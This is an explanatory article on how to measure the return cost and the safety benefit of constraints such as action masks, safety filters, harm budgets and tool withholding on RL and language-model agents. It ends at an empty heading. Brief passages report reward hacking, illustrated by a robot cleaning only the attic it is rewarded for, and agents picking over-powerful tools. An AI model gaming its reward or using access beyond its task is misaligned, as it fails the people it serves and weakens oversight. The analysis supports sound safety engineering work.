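# Measuring the return cost and the safety benefit of constraints on an agent's policies

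## Policies, returns and the constraints that restrict them

A safety constraint on an artificial agent is a rule that forbids some of what the agent could otherwise do. For example, a warehouse robot has to stop while a person stands in the aisle, and a coding assistant may read a company's files but not change them. Engineers accept such rules because they expect fewer accidents, even though the rules slow robots down and leave some tasks unfinished. Measuring these effects requires first establishing what the agent could do without the rule, what it can still do with it, and how to score the results. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and from operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as how to stock a warehouse or route a fleet.

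An unconstrained agent can do everything a constrained agent can, so the best behaviour under a constraint can at most equal the best behaviour without it on the score the designers used for training. Any benefit of the constraint must come from better behaviour in conditions the designers did not assume, or from reducing harms the score leaves out.

### The decision process and its return

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It dates from the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used it for problems such as managing inventory over time. The definitions below follow *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026).

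At each step the agent is in a state *s*, such as a delivery van being at a junction with half a tank of fuel. It takes an action *a*, such as turning left. The transition probabilities *P* give the chance of each possible next state, for example 0.9 that the van reaches the next junction and 0.1 that it ends up in a jam. Each step also brings a reward *r*, a number that may be negative. For the van, this is the parcel fee minus the cost of fuel and delay. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so anything from the past that still matters, like the fuel already burnt, has to be part of the state.

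A discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability, at each step, that the process stops and gives no further reward.

A **policy** π is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. "Turn left at the station" is part of a policy, and so is "turn left with probability 0.7". The **return** of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects on average:

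R(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over the randomness in the world and in the policy. Because the return is an average, a disaster that happens once in ten thousand drives lowers it by only a ten-thousandth of the damage, even if the van's owner would never recover from it.

The scale of the return is also arbitrary. Grand-Clément notes that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change which policies are best. Readers therefore can't interpret a loss of ten points of return until they know what a point is worth.

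A **policy class** Π is the set of policies that an agent's design allows it to follow. The widest class lets the agent use everything it has seen and done so far. A narrower class lets it use only the current state, and an even narrower one also forbids it to randomize. For learned agents, the class is usually the set of policies that a neural network of a given shape can express, one for each setting of its parameters. Judging a safety constraint involves two classes, the **baseline class** Π of policies available without the constraint and the **restricted class** Π′, the subset that the constraint allows.

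### The nominal model and the uncertainty set

All of this assumes that *P* is known, but it usually isn't. Instead, the designer averages a limited record of past drives and treats the result as the truth. These assumed conditions are the **nominal model**, P₀, and the return under them, R(π, P₀), is the **nominal return**. For the van, the nominal model might be that a certain bridge is open.

The trouble is that the return depends on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, and a policy that does well under the estimate may do badly under probabilities quite close to it. One remedy is to write down an **uncertainty set** U, containing all the conditions against which the designer wants protection. It can hold every *P* whose entries lie within some margin of the estimate, with a wider margin where the data are thin. It can also be a short list: bridge open, bridge closed. A policy's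 **worst-case return** is its lowest return over the set:

W(π) = min over P in U of R(π, P)

Researchers often describe this as a game in which the designer commits to a policy, and an adversary called Nature then picks the conditions in U that give that policy its lowest return. Grand-Clément mostly treats uncertain transitions. Rewards can also be uncertain, and that case is somewhat easier.

Restricting an agent's policies does not always make it safer, because a restriction can leave the nominal return unchanged and still lower the worst-case return. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent repeatedly returns to the same fork. One branch leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the uncertainty set contains both arrangements. An agent that knows the arrangement needs no memory, because it can take the good branch every time. If it does not know the arrangement, the best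 it can do without memory is to toss a coin at every visit. With memory, it can toss the coin once, see where it ended up, and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case return is about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it. A designer who ruled out memory would see no loss in the nominal model but would lose nearly half of the worst-case return.

### Four ways to restrict a policy class

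**Forbidding actions in given states.** The most direct restriction, called action masking, forbids certain actions in certain states. These have to include actions that make a later failure unavoidable, as well as those that cause one immediately. For example, a train at full speed a hundred metres from a blocked track has not crashed yet, but no action can now prevent the crash. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, therefore count an action as safe only if the agent can avoid failure forever from every state the action can lead to. Their restricted class contains the policies that give probability only to safe actions, and they prove that no larger class rules out failure with certainty.

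In practice the exact set of safe actions is rarely known. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes how actions are usually verified. A program deliberately overestimates the set of states an action could lead to and passes the action only if all of them are acceptable. As long as its model covers the real dynamics, the program never passes an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe one. So some of the return that an agent loses under a mask may be due to the crudeness of the check and bring no gain in safety.

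**Filtering.** A safety filter lets the agent propose any action, then checks whether it is safe. If it is, the filter passes it on; if not, the filter executes another action instead. The substitute can be a random safe action, an action from a simple fail-safe controller (such as braking or hovering), or the safe action closest to the one proposed. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if it always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. A perfect filter allows the same executable behaviour as a mask over the same actions.

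The methods may still affect learning differently. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking with both kinds of substitution on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor. All the methods kept the agent safe, but replacing unsafe actions outright gave the best average performance over five learning algorithms. A policy that doesn't account for its filter can also keep proposing the same unsafe action and oscillate as the filter overrides it each time. *FAITH* (2026), a filter design for high-dimensional systems, addresses this by training the task policy through the filter. The policy learns from return alone and adapts to the interventions, while the filter learns about safety separately.

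Oh and colleagues prove that an agent trained behind a perfect filter can reach the same long-run return as the best safe policy. They take this to show that the trade-off between safety and performance is "not inherent". This is true of the filter itself, but it is easy to read too broadly, because the theorem compares the agent only with the best policy in the restricted class. If the policy with the highest return overall passes through a forbidden state, the filter excludes it, however long the agent trains.

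**A budget on expected harm.** The third method forbids no particular action. It attaches a second number to each step, a cost *c* that records harm in the way that *r* records reward, and limits the total. A cost of 1 for each entry into an unsafe area would be typical. The agent then has to

maximize R(π, P) subject to C(π, P) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where *d* is the budget. There may be several costs, each with its own budget. This is the **constrained Markov decision process**, or CMDP, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit it to the mathematician Eitan Altman's 1999 book. Safety was not the original concern. The publisher, Routledge, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. Safe reinforcement learning took the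 form over, and Xu, Lang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, put the point of it in the terms used here: the constraints "restrict the set of allowable policies".

Under a budget, unlike under a mask, the best policy may have to randomize. Suppose a robot makes one trip and can take either a fast aisle with an expected harm of 1 or a slow aisle with none, and the budget for expected harm is 0.3. Always taking the fast aisle would exceed the budget, so the best policy takes it with probability 0.3, which uses the whole budget, and otherwise takes the slow one.

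Because the limit applies to an average, a budget of 0.01 crashes per trip permits a policy that crashes once in a hundred trips, however bad the crash. Oh and colleagues object to CMDPs in safety-critical work for this reason. A budget of zero makes the constraint an outright prohibition, and an infinite budget reduces the CMDP to an ordinary MDP. Some limits have to hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues mention the torque on a robot's joints, which can ruin the hardware if it goes too high even once, and the altitude band of a drone. Engineers often enforce such limits with a filter.

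**Withholding tools or information.** Many current agents are language models that use software tools to search files, send messages and run code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request by the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. Each invocation is an action in the MDP, so withholding a tool removes those actions from every state. The paper cites a study that found 177,436 agent tools published between November 2024 and February 2026.

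Under least privilege, a long-standing principle of computer security, a program should get only the permissions its task requires. Agents often get far more. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) reports that an agent typically has access to all its tools whether the task needs them or not, and that providers respond by advising users to switch tools on by hand. In an example from *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), signing an agent in with one common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every code repository the user can reach. The paper also cites a test of 11 language-model agents on 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than the job needed in over 30% of cases. A weaker tool would have been enough in those cases, which suggests that withholding the stronger one would have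 had little or no effect on task performance.

Withholding information from an agent leaves all its actions available but removes every policy that would act differently depending on the hidden fact, since the agent cannot treat two situations differently if they look the same to it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) describes a component called the data minimizer that restricts both actions and information. For each request, it limits which tools the agent may use, with which settings, and how much of the user's profile the agent sees.

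Removing tools gives less precise control over agents that operate a computer through its screen, because such an agent has one all-purpose means of acting and may have no separate "delete" tool to remove. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* includes computer, browser and phone agents among those that fine-grained tool permissions do not fit well. For agents that do have distinct tools, Surapani and colleagues want a permission decision at each call, based on the specific operation, target and user, instead of one broad permission at the start. Such a check is also a mask, but one that depends on the state.

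### Where the idea of a price comes from

Operations research and AI safety separately arrived at the idea that one can state how much is given up for protection. In operations research, the phrase "price of robustness" goes back to *The Price of Robustness*, a 2004 paper by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim on how much of the optimum a planner gives up for a plan that survives errors in the data. The corresponding phrase in AI safety is "alignment tax", which Wiktionary traces to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano (2020) describes the tax in *Current work in AI alignment* as the cost of insisting on AI systems that are aligned with human values.

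In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used "alignment tax" for the worry that aligned models may perform worse than raw ones. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. This measure compares two particular trained models, neither of which need be the best of its kind, whereas operations researchers compare the best plan with the best protected plan.

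### The running example

A delivery agent must get a parcel across a river and has four options. Each option is one policy, and the agent commits to one at the depot, before it can know whether the bridge is open. In the nominal model, the bridge is open. The uncertainty set contains two conditions, open and closed. If the bridge is closed, a van that drives up to it gets stuck with its load. Policies that use the other two roads also earn less when the bridge is closed, because those roads carry its traffic. The safety constraint forbids taking the bridge.

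| Route | Return, bridge open (nominal) | Return, bridge closed | In the restricted class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 100 | −200 | No |
| Main road | 94 | 60 | Yes |
| Ring road | 80 | 60 | Yes |
| Staying put | 0 | 0 | Yes |

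## Write the cost and the benefit as two separate differences

If the bridge is open, the rule against using it lowers the delivery agent's return by 6 points, because the best remaining road returns 94 instead of 100. If the bridge is closed, the rule raises the return by 260 points, because the agent collects 60 on the main road instead of losing 200 at the bridge. It is clearer to report the two differences separately, because their average would depend heavily on how often the bridge closes, which has nothing to do with the rule.

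### Forbidding policies never raises the best score

Let *f* be any score that gives each policy a number, and let the restricted class Π′ be a subset of the baseline class Π. The proof that Π′ cannot have the higher maximum takes two lines:

1. Let π′ be the policy in Π′ with the highest score. It also belongs to Π, because every policy in Π′ does.
2. The best score in Π is at least the score of any policy in Π, so max over Π of *f*(π) ≥ *f*(π′) = max over Π′ of *f*(π).

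The proof works for any *f*, as long as both sides use the same one. It could be the nominal return, the average return over a year of weather, or the worst-case return. Forbidding the bridge therefore doesn't make a better worst case available. The best worst-case return is 60 among all four routes and still 60 among the three permitted routes. People often describe a safety constraint as trading nominal return for worst-case return, which wrongly suggests that the constraint raises the best worst-case return available.

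A constraint can change which policy the designer ends up with. The **selection objective** *f* is the score the designer uses to choose a policy, and the **evaluation objective** *g* is the score people then use to judge it. Let π_b be the policy in Π with the highest *f*, and π_r the policy in Π′ with the highest *f*. The inequality guarantees that *f*(π_r) ≤ *f*(π_b), but it does not determine which policy scores higher on *g*. The constraint can help only if *f* and *g* differ, as when a company trains its van on open-bridge days but judges it by how it handles closures.

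All this concerns the best policy in each class, which training may not find. In one experiment by Oh and colleagues, a simulated car had to circle quickly inside a square wall. A car with one of their safety filters earned a clearly higher return than one with the same learning algorithm and no filter. The unfiltered car could have driven exactly the same way, so training must not have found its best policy.

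One form of this mismatch is called reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines two reward functions as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a household robot earns reward only for cleaning the attic, but its owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. Cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms under the robot's reward, but lower under the owner's, 1 against 2. The bridge and the main road are a similar pair, because the bridge has a higher nominal return but a much lower worst-case return.

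Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent may randomize freely, such reversals exist for any two reward functions, unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Limiting the agent to a finite set of policies can remove the reversals, but limiting it to policies that already score well on the proxy reward does not. For example, no two of the three permitted routes change order when the bridge closes. Reversals reappear if the van may randomize. Taking the main road half the time and otherwise staying put returns 47 with the bridge open and 30 with it closed, while taking the ring road 55% of the time returns 44 and 33.

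That reversal is harmless because always taking the main road gives both the highest nominal return and the highest worst-case return in the restricted class. A constraint therefore only has to remove the reversals that affect the designer's choice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also argues that requiring no reversals is too strict, and that a definition of reward hacking should set a threshold for the true reward and count only results below it.

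### The two definitions

The **nominal price** of a constraint is the best nominal return in the baseline class minus the best nominal return in the restricted class:

price = max over Π of R(π, P₀) − max over Π′ of R(π, P₀)

The **off-nominal benefit** is the improvement of the restricted agent over the baseline agent on some measure *g* other than nominal return:

benefit = g(π_r) − g(π_b)

For the ban on the bridge, the cost is 100 − 94 = 6. With worst-case return as *g*, the benefit is 60 − (−200) = 260. The cost can never be negative, by the subset inequality. The benefit can be positive or negative, and it can be zero even when the cost is high. For example, if the van already couldn't use the bridge and a rule then banned the main road, the agent would switch to the ring road, losing 14 points of nominal return and gaining nothing when the bridge is closed.

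Each definition compares two agents under one measure, which the literature on robust optimization does not always do. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) defines the price of robustness as the gap between the nominal value of the nominal solution and the worst-case value of the robust one. In the delivery example, that is 100 − 60 = 40. But 34 of those 40 points come from extra traffic on the main road when the bridge closes, and the constraint doesn't cause the closure. The guide accepts this measure when the objective is certain but discourages it when the objective is uncertain, because the measure then compares two different scenarios.

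Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025), in *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, avoid this by measuring the loss only in the nominal scenario. They also separate what an engineer must fix in advance, such as the size of a plant's equipment, from what an operator can adjust later, such as the temperature in a reactor. Before measuring the loss from a robust design, they let the operator choose the best settings for nominal conditions. The equivalent for an agent is to let it use everything the constraint still permits. If the agent can see that the bridge is open but keeps driving as though it were closed, the measured loss includes some that the constraint does not require.

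Even a correctly measured price leaves out the benefit. *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015) calls the usual price of robustness "a rather pessimistic view" because it counts the robust solution's extra cost under nominal conditions but not what the solution may save under other conditions.

The benefit can be measured in something other than return. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with four patients who receive either surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages produces the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases it harms patients, meaning that they do worse than they would have done with medication. Using surgery only at the first stage lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter. The cost is one point of total outcome, and the benefit is a 25-percentage-point drop in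 the harm rate.

Subtracting the cost from the benefit requires deciding how much outcome a given reduction in harm is worth. Li and colleagues make that decision explicit with a weight β, and train on the outcome minus β times the harm rate. If β reflects what the doctors care about, selection and evaluation use the same score, and a separate ban on second-stage surgery can no longer help. A mismatch between the selection and evaluation objectives can therefore be corrected either by changing the score used for selection or by forbidding the policies that the wrong score would favour.

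The benefit depends more on the agent's choice within the restricted class in some cases than in others. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) describes a simulated quadcopter that may switch only among controller settings that keep it safe. Over 40 flights, the trained policy averaged a reward of −1,873, while a policy that picked permitted settings at random averaged −2,353. The worst tilt was about the same for both, so the restricted class provided the safety and training mainly improved efficiency. In the delivery example, the restricted class guarantees less because it includes both taking the main road, with a worst-case return of 60, and staying put, with a worst-case return of 0.

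### Which agent should the constraint be compared with?

The benefit is 260 if the designer would otherwise have selected the van's route for nominal return. But a designer who cares about closures could select for worst-case return instead. The agent would then avoid the bridge even without the constraint, so the constraint would add nothing.

Compared with the best robust agent, the worst-case benefit of any constraint, however well chosen, is at most zero. The restricted agent's worst-case return cannot exceed the best worst-case return in the restricted class, which cannot exceed the best in the full class. The table gives both comparisons for three rules. In each case, the agent takes the permitted route with the highest nominal return.

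| Rule | Route taken | Nominal price | Worst-case benefit over the nominal agent | Worst-case benefit over the best robust agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bridge | Main road | 6 | 260 | 0 |
| No bridge or main road | Ring road | 20 | 260 | 0 |
| No roads at all | Staying put | 100 | 200 | −60 |

One reason to compare with the nominal agent is that the company would actually deploy it. A manager deciding whether to adopt the rule needs to know what would change, and an ideal robust agent that nobody has built is of little help. The robust agent may also be hard to build, because engineers have to specify the uncertainty set and then optimize the worst case over it, which for a learned agent is much harder than ordinary training. If they leave the closed bridge out of the set, the "robust" agent takes the bridge like any other. The ban works even then, and an inspector can check it without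 studying how the company trained the agent.

The argument for comparing with the robust agent is that almost any constraint looks good against a bad enough baseline. Forbidding all roads gives a worst-case benefit of 200 over the nominal agent, even though the van then never delivers a parcel. Compared with the robust agent, the same constraint gives a worst-case loss of 60. This comparison also shows that the whole benefit of banning the bridge comes from correcting for a poor selection objective, which the designer might be able to fix directly.

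Evaluators should report both comparisons where possible. The nominal agent is the right comparator for deciding whether to add a rule to an existing system, and the robust agent is right for deciding whether the rule is the best protection available. In the table, the two benefits always differ by 260, which is what better selection alone would gain without forbidding anything.

Better selection also lowers nominal return. The robust agent that takes the main road gives up 6 points, the same as the constrained agent. It could easily give up more, because the ring road has the same worst-case return and a designer who looks only at the worst case has no reason to prefer the main road. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* contains a more striking example, in which two solutions to a small planning problem have the same worst-case value of 31. Dividing the uncertainty set into ten parts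 and averaging the worst value in each gives 32.5 for one solution and 64.3 for the other. Optimizing a second time, with the worst case held fixed, produced the better solution. A fair robust comparator needs the same second optimization, since otherwise the constrained agent may look better only because of how the designer happened to break a tie.

Researchers also use comparators that require probabilities. Suppose the bridge is closed on one day in ten. The bridge route then returns 70 on average and the main road 90.6. The guide calls the difference between the average results of the two solutions the "actual price of robustness". Here it is −20.6, so the main road saves money on average. An agent that always knew in advance whether the bridge was open would average 96, which is 5.4 more than the main road. The guide calls this gap the price of uncertainty, and it is the most that a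 company using the main road should pay per trip for a perfect forecast. Neither figure is a nominal price, and both change with the probability of closure. The break-even probability is the probability of closure at which the ban on the bridge neither saves nor loses money on average.

Finally, the return cost of banning the bridge is zero if the comparator is the best policy in the restricted class, as in the theorem by Oh and colleagues, because the main road is the best route the ban permits.

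### What a percentage price means

A 6-point loss in return is hard to judge, so researchers often express it as a percentage of the best baseline return, which here gives 6%. But that percentage depends on where the zero of the return is set, which is usually arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every return in the delivery example would raise the best baseline return from 100 to 1,100. The loss would still be 6 points, but the percentage would fall to about 0.5%.

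A normalized return cost avoids this by dividing the lost return by the difference between the best baseline agent's return and a reference agent's return. If the reference agent stays put and gets a return of 0, the normalized cost is 6 / (100 − 0), or 6%. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change that difference.

| Version of the example | Absolute price | Relative price | Normalized price (reference: staying put) |
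|---|---|---|---|
| Original returns | 6 | 6% | 6% |
| 1,000 added to every return | 6 | 0.5% | 6% |
| Every return multiplied by 10 | 60 | 6% | 6% |

The absolute price is the best choice when a point of return has a concrete meaning, such as a dollar or a minute of delay, but it is useless for comparing a warehouse robot with a chess program. The relative price suits quantities with a natural zero. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) uses it, dividing the total utility lost through a fair allocation by the largest total utility available. Utilities in that setting are never negative, so the percentage has a clear meaning.

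In reinforcement learning, a reward of zero often has no special meaning, which can make percentages of reward hard to interpret. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports that an algorithm called SafeQIL kept 46% of the baseline reward on one task. Elsewhere in the paper, its reward was −0.62 and −3.81, and a share of the baseline would make little sense for those results. The paper's safety percentages, such as a 76% reduction in the cost of violations, are easier to interpret because a cost of zero means that the agent committed no violations.

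A weakness of the normalized price is that it depends heavily on the reference agent. If the reference picks one of the four routes at random, its nominal return is 68.5 and the price of the ban rises from 6% to 19%. If the reference takes the ring road, the price is 30%. All three percentages are correct, but readers can't interpret them without knowing the reference. It is safest to report the raw returns of all the agents, so that readers can calculate whichever version they need.

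A system with several goals needs a separate measure of loss for each goal. Schwientek and colleagues list what a chemical plant loses on each performance measure when it is made robust. These measures could include cost, quality and environmental impact. Adding the losses together would require weights, and different owners of the plant may reasonably choose different ones.

### When the safe architecture adds something new

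The subset inequality requires only that the constrained agent's policy belong to the baseline class. A ban on the bridge meets this condition, but an architecture that adds a fallback controller may produce a policy outside that class.

The baseline agent in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) is a trained neural network whose action depends only on the current state. The wrapper adds a simpler fallback controller that reliably reaches the goal. At each step, the wrapper compares an estimate of the network's future return with the last stored value. If the estimate is higher by at least a set margin, the wrapper lets the network act and stores the new value. Otherwise, it usually runs the fallback, but it still lets the network act with a probability that shrinks over time.

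The wrapped agent can therefore act differently in the same state, depending on the time and the stored value. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this, so the wrapped policy is outside the baseline class. The difference in best nominal return can then be negative, and Malaniya and colleagues report cases where the combination collects more reward than either controller alone.

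Memory alone does not explain such a gain. Li and colleagues recall the standard result that if the state contains everything relevant, some policy that looks only at the current state achieves as high an expected return as any policy with memory. If the best wrapped policy beats the best baseline policy under nominal conditions, the baseline class must have lacked something else. The network may be too small to represent the best policy, or the agent may not observe the full state. Memory alone can, however, raise worst-case return, as in the example of the fork with an unknown arrangement.

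Filters can raise the same problem. Oh and colleagues' filter always outputs an action that the agent could have chosen, so the inequality holds if the baseline class is the set of all policies. But if the class contains only the policies that a network of a certain size can express, the network and filter together may express policies that the network alone cannot.

The remedy is to separate the new equipment from the rule that comes with it. Suppose a safety package for the delivery agent combines the bridge ban with a pass for a new ferry, which returns 103 when the bridge is open. The agent earns 103 with the package and 100 without it, so the package appears to have a return cost of −3. But an agent with the ferry pass and no ban would also earn 103, so the pass adds 3 points and the ban has no return cost once the ferry is available.

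For the wrapper, the equivalent baseline class contains every behaviour the combined system could produce under any settings. Malaniya and colleagues note that a designer can make the system behave almost exactly like the original network over a limited period by setting the initial probability of trusting the network close to one and letting that probability decay very slowly. So the wrapper by itself widens the range of possible behaviour. The constraint is the requirement to use settings that hand control to the fallback, and its return cost is the difference between the best result under any settings and the best result under those.

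## Estimate the nominal price from trained agents

The ban on the bridge has a known nominal price of 6 points because the example lists every route and its return. Nobody can list all the policies of a neural network, and training produces only one of them, usually not the best. Researchers therefore train one agent with the constraint and one without it, and subtract the constrained agent's return from the unconstrained agent's. This gap can be far from the nominal price and can even have the opposite sign.

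### What the measured gap contains

Let B be the best nominal return in the baseline class and b the nominal return of the baseline agent that training produced. Let B′ and b′ be the same quantities for the restricted class. The **training shortfall** of an agent is the best return in its class minus its own return, so it is B − b for the baseline agent and B′ − b′ for the restricted agent. Adding and subtracting B and B′ gives

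b − b′ = (B − B′) + (B′ − b′) − (B − b)

or, in words,

measured gap = nominal price + training shortfall of the restricted agent − training shortfall of the baseline agent

Poor training of the restricted agent makes the constraint look more expensive than it is. Poor training of the baseline agent makes it look cheaper, or even profitable. Suppose that training sometimes leaves the delivery agent with a policy that splits its trips evenly between the best available route and the ring road:

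| Baseline agent | Restricted agent | Baseline shortfall | Restricted shortfall | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bridge: 100 | Always main road: 94 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Half bridge, half ring road: 90 | Always main road: 94 | 10 | 0 | −4 |
| Always bridge: 100 | Half main road, half ring road: 87 | 0 | 7 | 13 |
| Half bridge, half ring road: 90 | Half main road, half ring road: 87 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

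The nominal price is 6 in every row. In the second row, the ban seems to raise the nominal return by 4 points, although the baseline agent could also have taken the main road.

A negative gap still gives a lower bound on the baseline agent's shortfall. The price and the restricted agent's shortfall cannot be negative, so a gap of −4 means that the baseline agent falls short by at least 4. The evaluator can also use the restricted agent's policy as the baseline, since it earns a higher return and belongs to the baseline class. This raises the estimate from −4 to 0, which is still too low but closer to 6.

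The shortfall can remain after the learning curve levels off. In the circling-car task of Oh and colleagues, an agent trained without a filter earned less than one trained with a filter, even though the unfiltered agent's return levelled off within the training budget and varied little across five runs. The unfiltered agent used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. The filter simulates each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and passes the action only if the car can still come to a safe stop. The likely reason for the difference is that the task rewards speed, so an exploring car keeps hitting the wall. The filter blocks those attempts, so more of the training data comes from useful driving. On a second task, driving to a fixed goal between pillars, the direct path is often clear, and the two agents earned nearly the same.

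In the same experiments, an agent trained with the algorithm from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which limits expected harm, earned much less return than the others on the goal task after the shared budget of 100,000 training steps. It caught up when Oh and colleagues trained it until it converged.

Their SAC baseline was also partly constrained. Its episodes ended at the first violation, which cut off all later reward and taught the agent to avoid violations. The comparison is therefore between a strict safety method and a soft one. If an agent could earn more reward by crossing the wall, the estimate of the nominal price would leave out that extra reward.

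### A wrapped pendulum controller that outscores its own network

The wrapper by Malaniya and colleagues produced large negative gaps in November 2026. It switches between a trained network and a reliable fallback controller. In one of their tasks, a motor must bring a pendulum upright and hold it there for the rest of a 200-step episode. Every reward is zero or negative, so returns closer to zero are better. They tested networks saved at three stages of training, alone and inside the wrapper. The table uses their "Guarded" setting, in which the probability that the wrapper lets the network act regardless of its estimated return starts at 1 and shrinks by about 5% per step.

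| Saved network | Network alone | Wrapped network | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-return | −1,096 | −376 | −721 |
| Mid-return | −703 | −258 | −445 |
| High-return | −341 | −203 | −138 |

The gap shrinks as the network improves, as the decomposition predicts when most of the gap is baseline shortfall. In the first row, the wrapped network did about as well as the fallback controller alone, which earned −373, so the apparent gain came almost entirely from overriding a bad network. In the last row, the wrapped network did better than either the network or the fallback controller alone. But the network receives the pendulum's full state, so a large enough network should be able to match or nearly match the wrapped agent. The gap of −138 is therefore mostly evidence that this network was far from the best one.

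The way Malaniya and colleagues chose the networks made a shortfall likely. They divided the range of returns from a training run into three equal intervals and took the network closest to the middle of each. The "high-return" network is therefore only about five sixths of the way up the range, and the best network of the run may well have scored higher. This was sensible for their purpose, which was to test the wrapper on networks of different quality, but anyone estimating the nominal price should use the best baseline available.

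They also trained a network under the constraint that the pendulum finish upright in at least 95% of episodes. Its return was −274, again better than the unconstrained network's −341. However, only the constrained network received the elapsed time in the episode as input, so its possible policies are not a subset of the baseline's. A clean comparison would require giving both networks this input.

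Comparing the wrapper's own settings gives a better estimate of how much its restrictions reduce return. In a task where a robot can collect a treasure on the way to its goal, the tightest of six settings earned 23.4 and the best earned 34.3, a loss of about 11 points. On the pendulum with the high-return network, Guarded was the best of the six settings, so it had no measured loss.

Malaniya and colleagues ran each pair of agents from the same 100 starting positions and tested the differences in return. They state that these tests apply to the particular saved networks. The results are therefore useful to an operator about to deploy one of those networks, but a designer can't use them to determine what would happen if the training were repeated.

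The choice of test also matters. In a task where a cart has to swing up a pole, the high-return network averaged −625 alone and −481 under Guarded. The gap of −144 is slightly larger than the pendulum's, but it was not significant in a signed-rank test. That test uses the order of the differences and not their actual size, so a few disastrous episodes have limited influence on the result. The network alone failed to finish in the goal region in 8% of trials, and these episodes probably account for much of the difference in averages. Since a price is a difference between averages, the evaluator needs an interval for the average difference. For the pendulum, treating the two published averages as independent gives −138 ± 72.

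### Filtering a finished agent overstates the price

The easiest experiment is to add a filter to a trained agent and measure how much return it loses. Suppose the delivery agent has learned to take the bridge, and the company then installs a filter that keeps the van at the depot whenever the agent proposes the bridge. The return drops from 100 to 0. If the filter sends the van along the ring road instead, the return drops to 80. An agent trained with either filter in place would learn to propose the main road and earn 94. So the filter itself lowers the return by 6, and the rest of the measured loss of 100 or 20 arises because the agent was trained without it.

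On longer tasks the problem can build up. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that an unsafe policy can trigger frequent or large interventions, which may take the system far from the behaviour it was trained to produce. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied this with a small Crazyflie drone, in simulation and in reality. They found that keeping a safety filter separate from the controller often hurts performance, and that including the filter in training improves it because the controller learns to account for the filter.

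*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes three ways to combine a filter with learning:

- **Filter only at deployment.** This is simple, but the policy may never learn to act safely.
- **Filter during training.** Exploration is safer, but the policy may come to rely on the filter.
- **Tell the policy about the filter.** The designer adds information about corrections or safety margins to the training, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself.

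The book also advises training the agent's value estimates on the executed action. Otherwise the delivery agent would record a return of 0 for "taking the bridge" when the van never left the depot. Oh and colleagues instead treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns the value of proposing an action. Both approaches can give a fair estimate of the nominal price if the filter stays on during evaluation.

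Despite the theorem by Oh and colleagues about perfect filters, a finite training run may still leave the restricted agent an unknown distance short of the best safe policy. Real filters are also often learned approximations, and *FAITH* notes that its equivalence result gives no guarantee for the learned filter that is deployed.

Training with a safety filter can raise an agent's return overall, even if the filter seems to lower it a lot at first. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter corrected a drifting car heavily in early training, and episodes still ended early because the car strayed too far from its path. Later the car needed fewer corrections, and overall the filter sped up learning and raised the average reward. Where retraining from scratch is impractical, designers can fine-tune a trained policy with the filter installed,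 as *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) does for humanoid robots.

The gap in return from filtering a finished agent is still worth reporting, because it is what a company would lose by adding the filter today. The gap after retraining is the better estimate of the nominal price. Subtracting the second gap from the first gives the return that retraining recovers.

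### A parking filter measured in two different worlds

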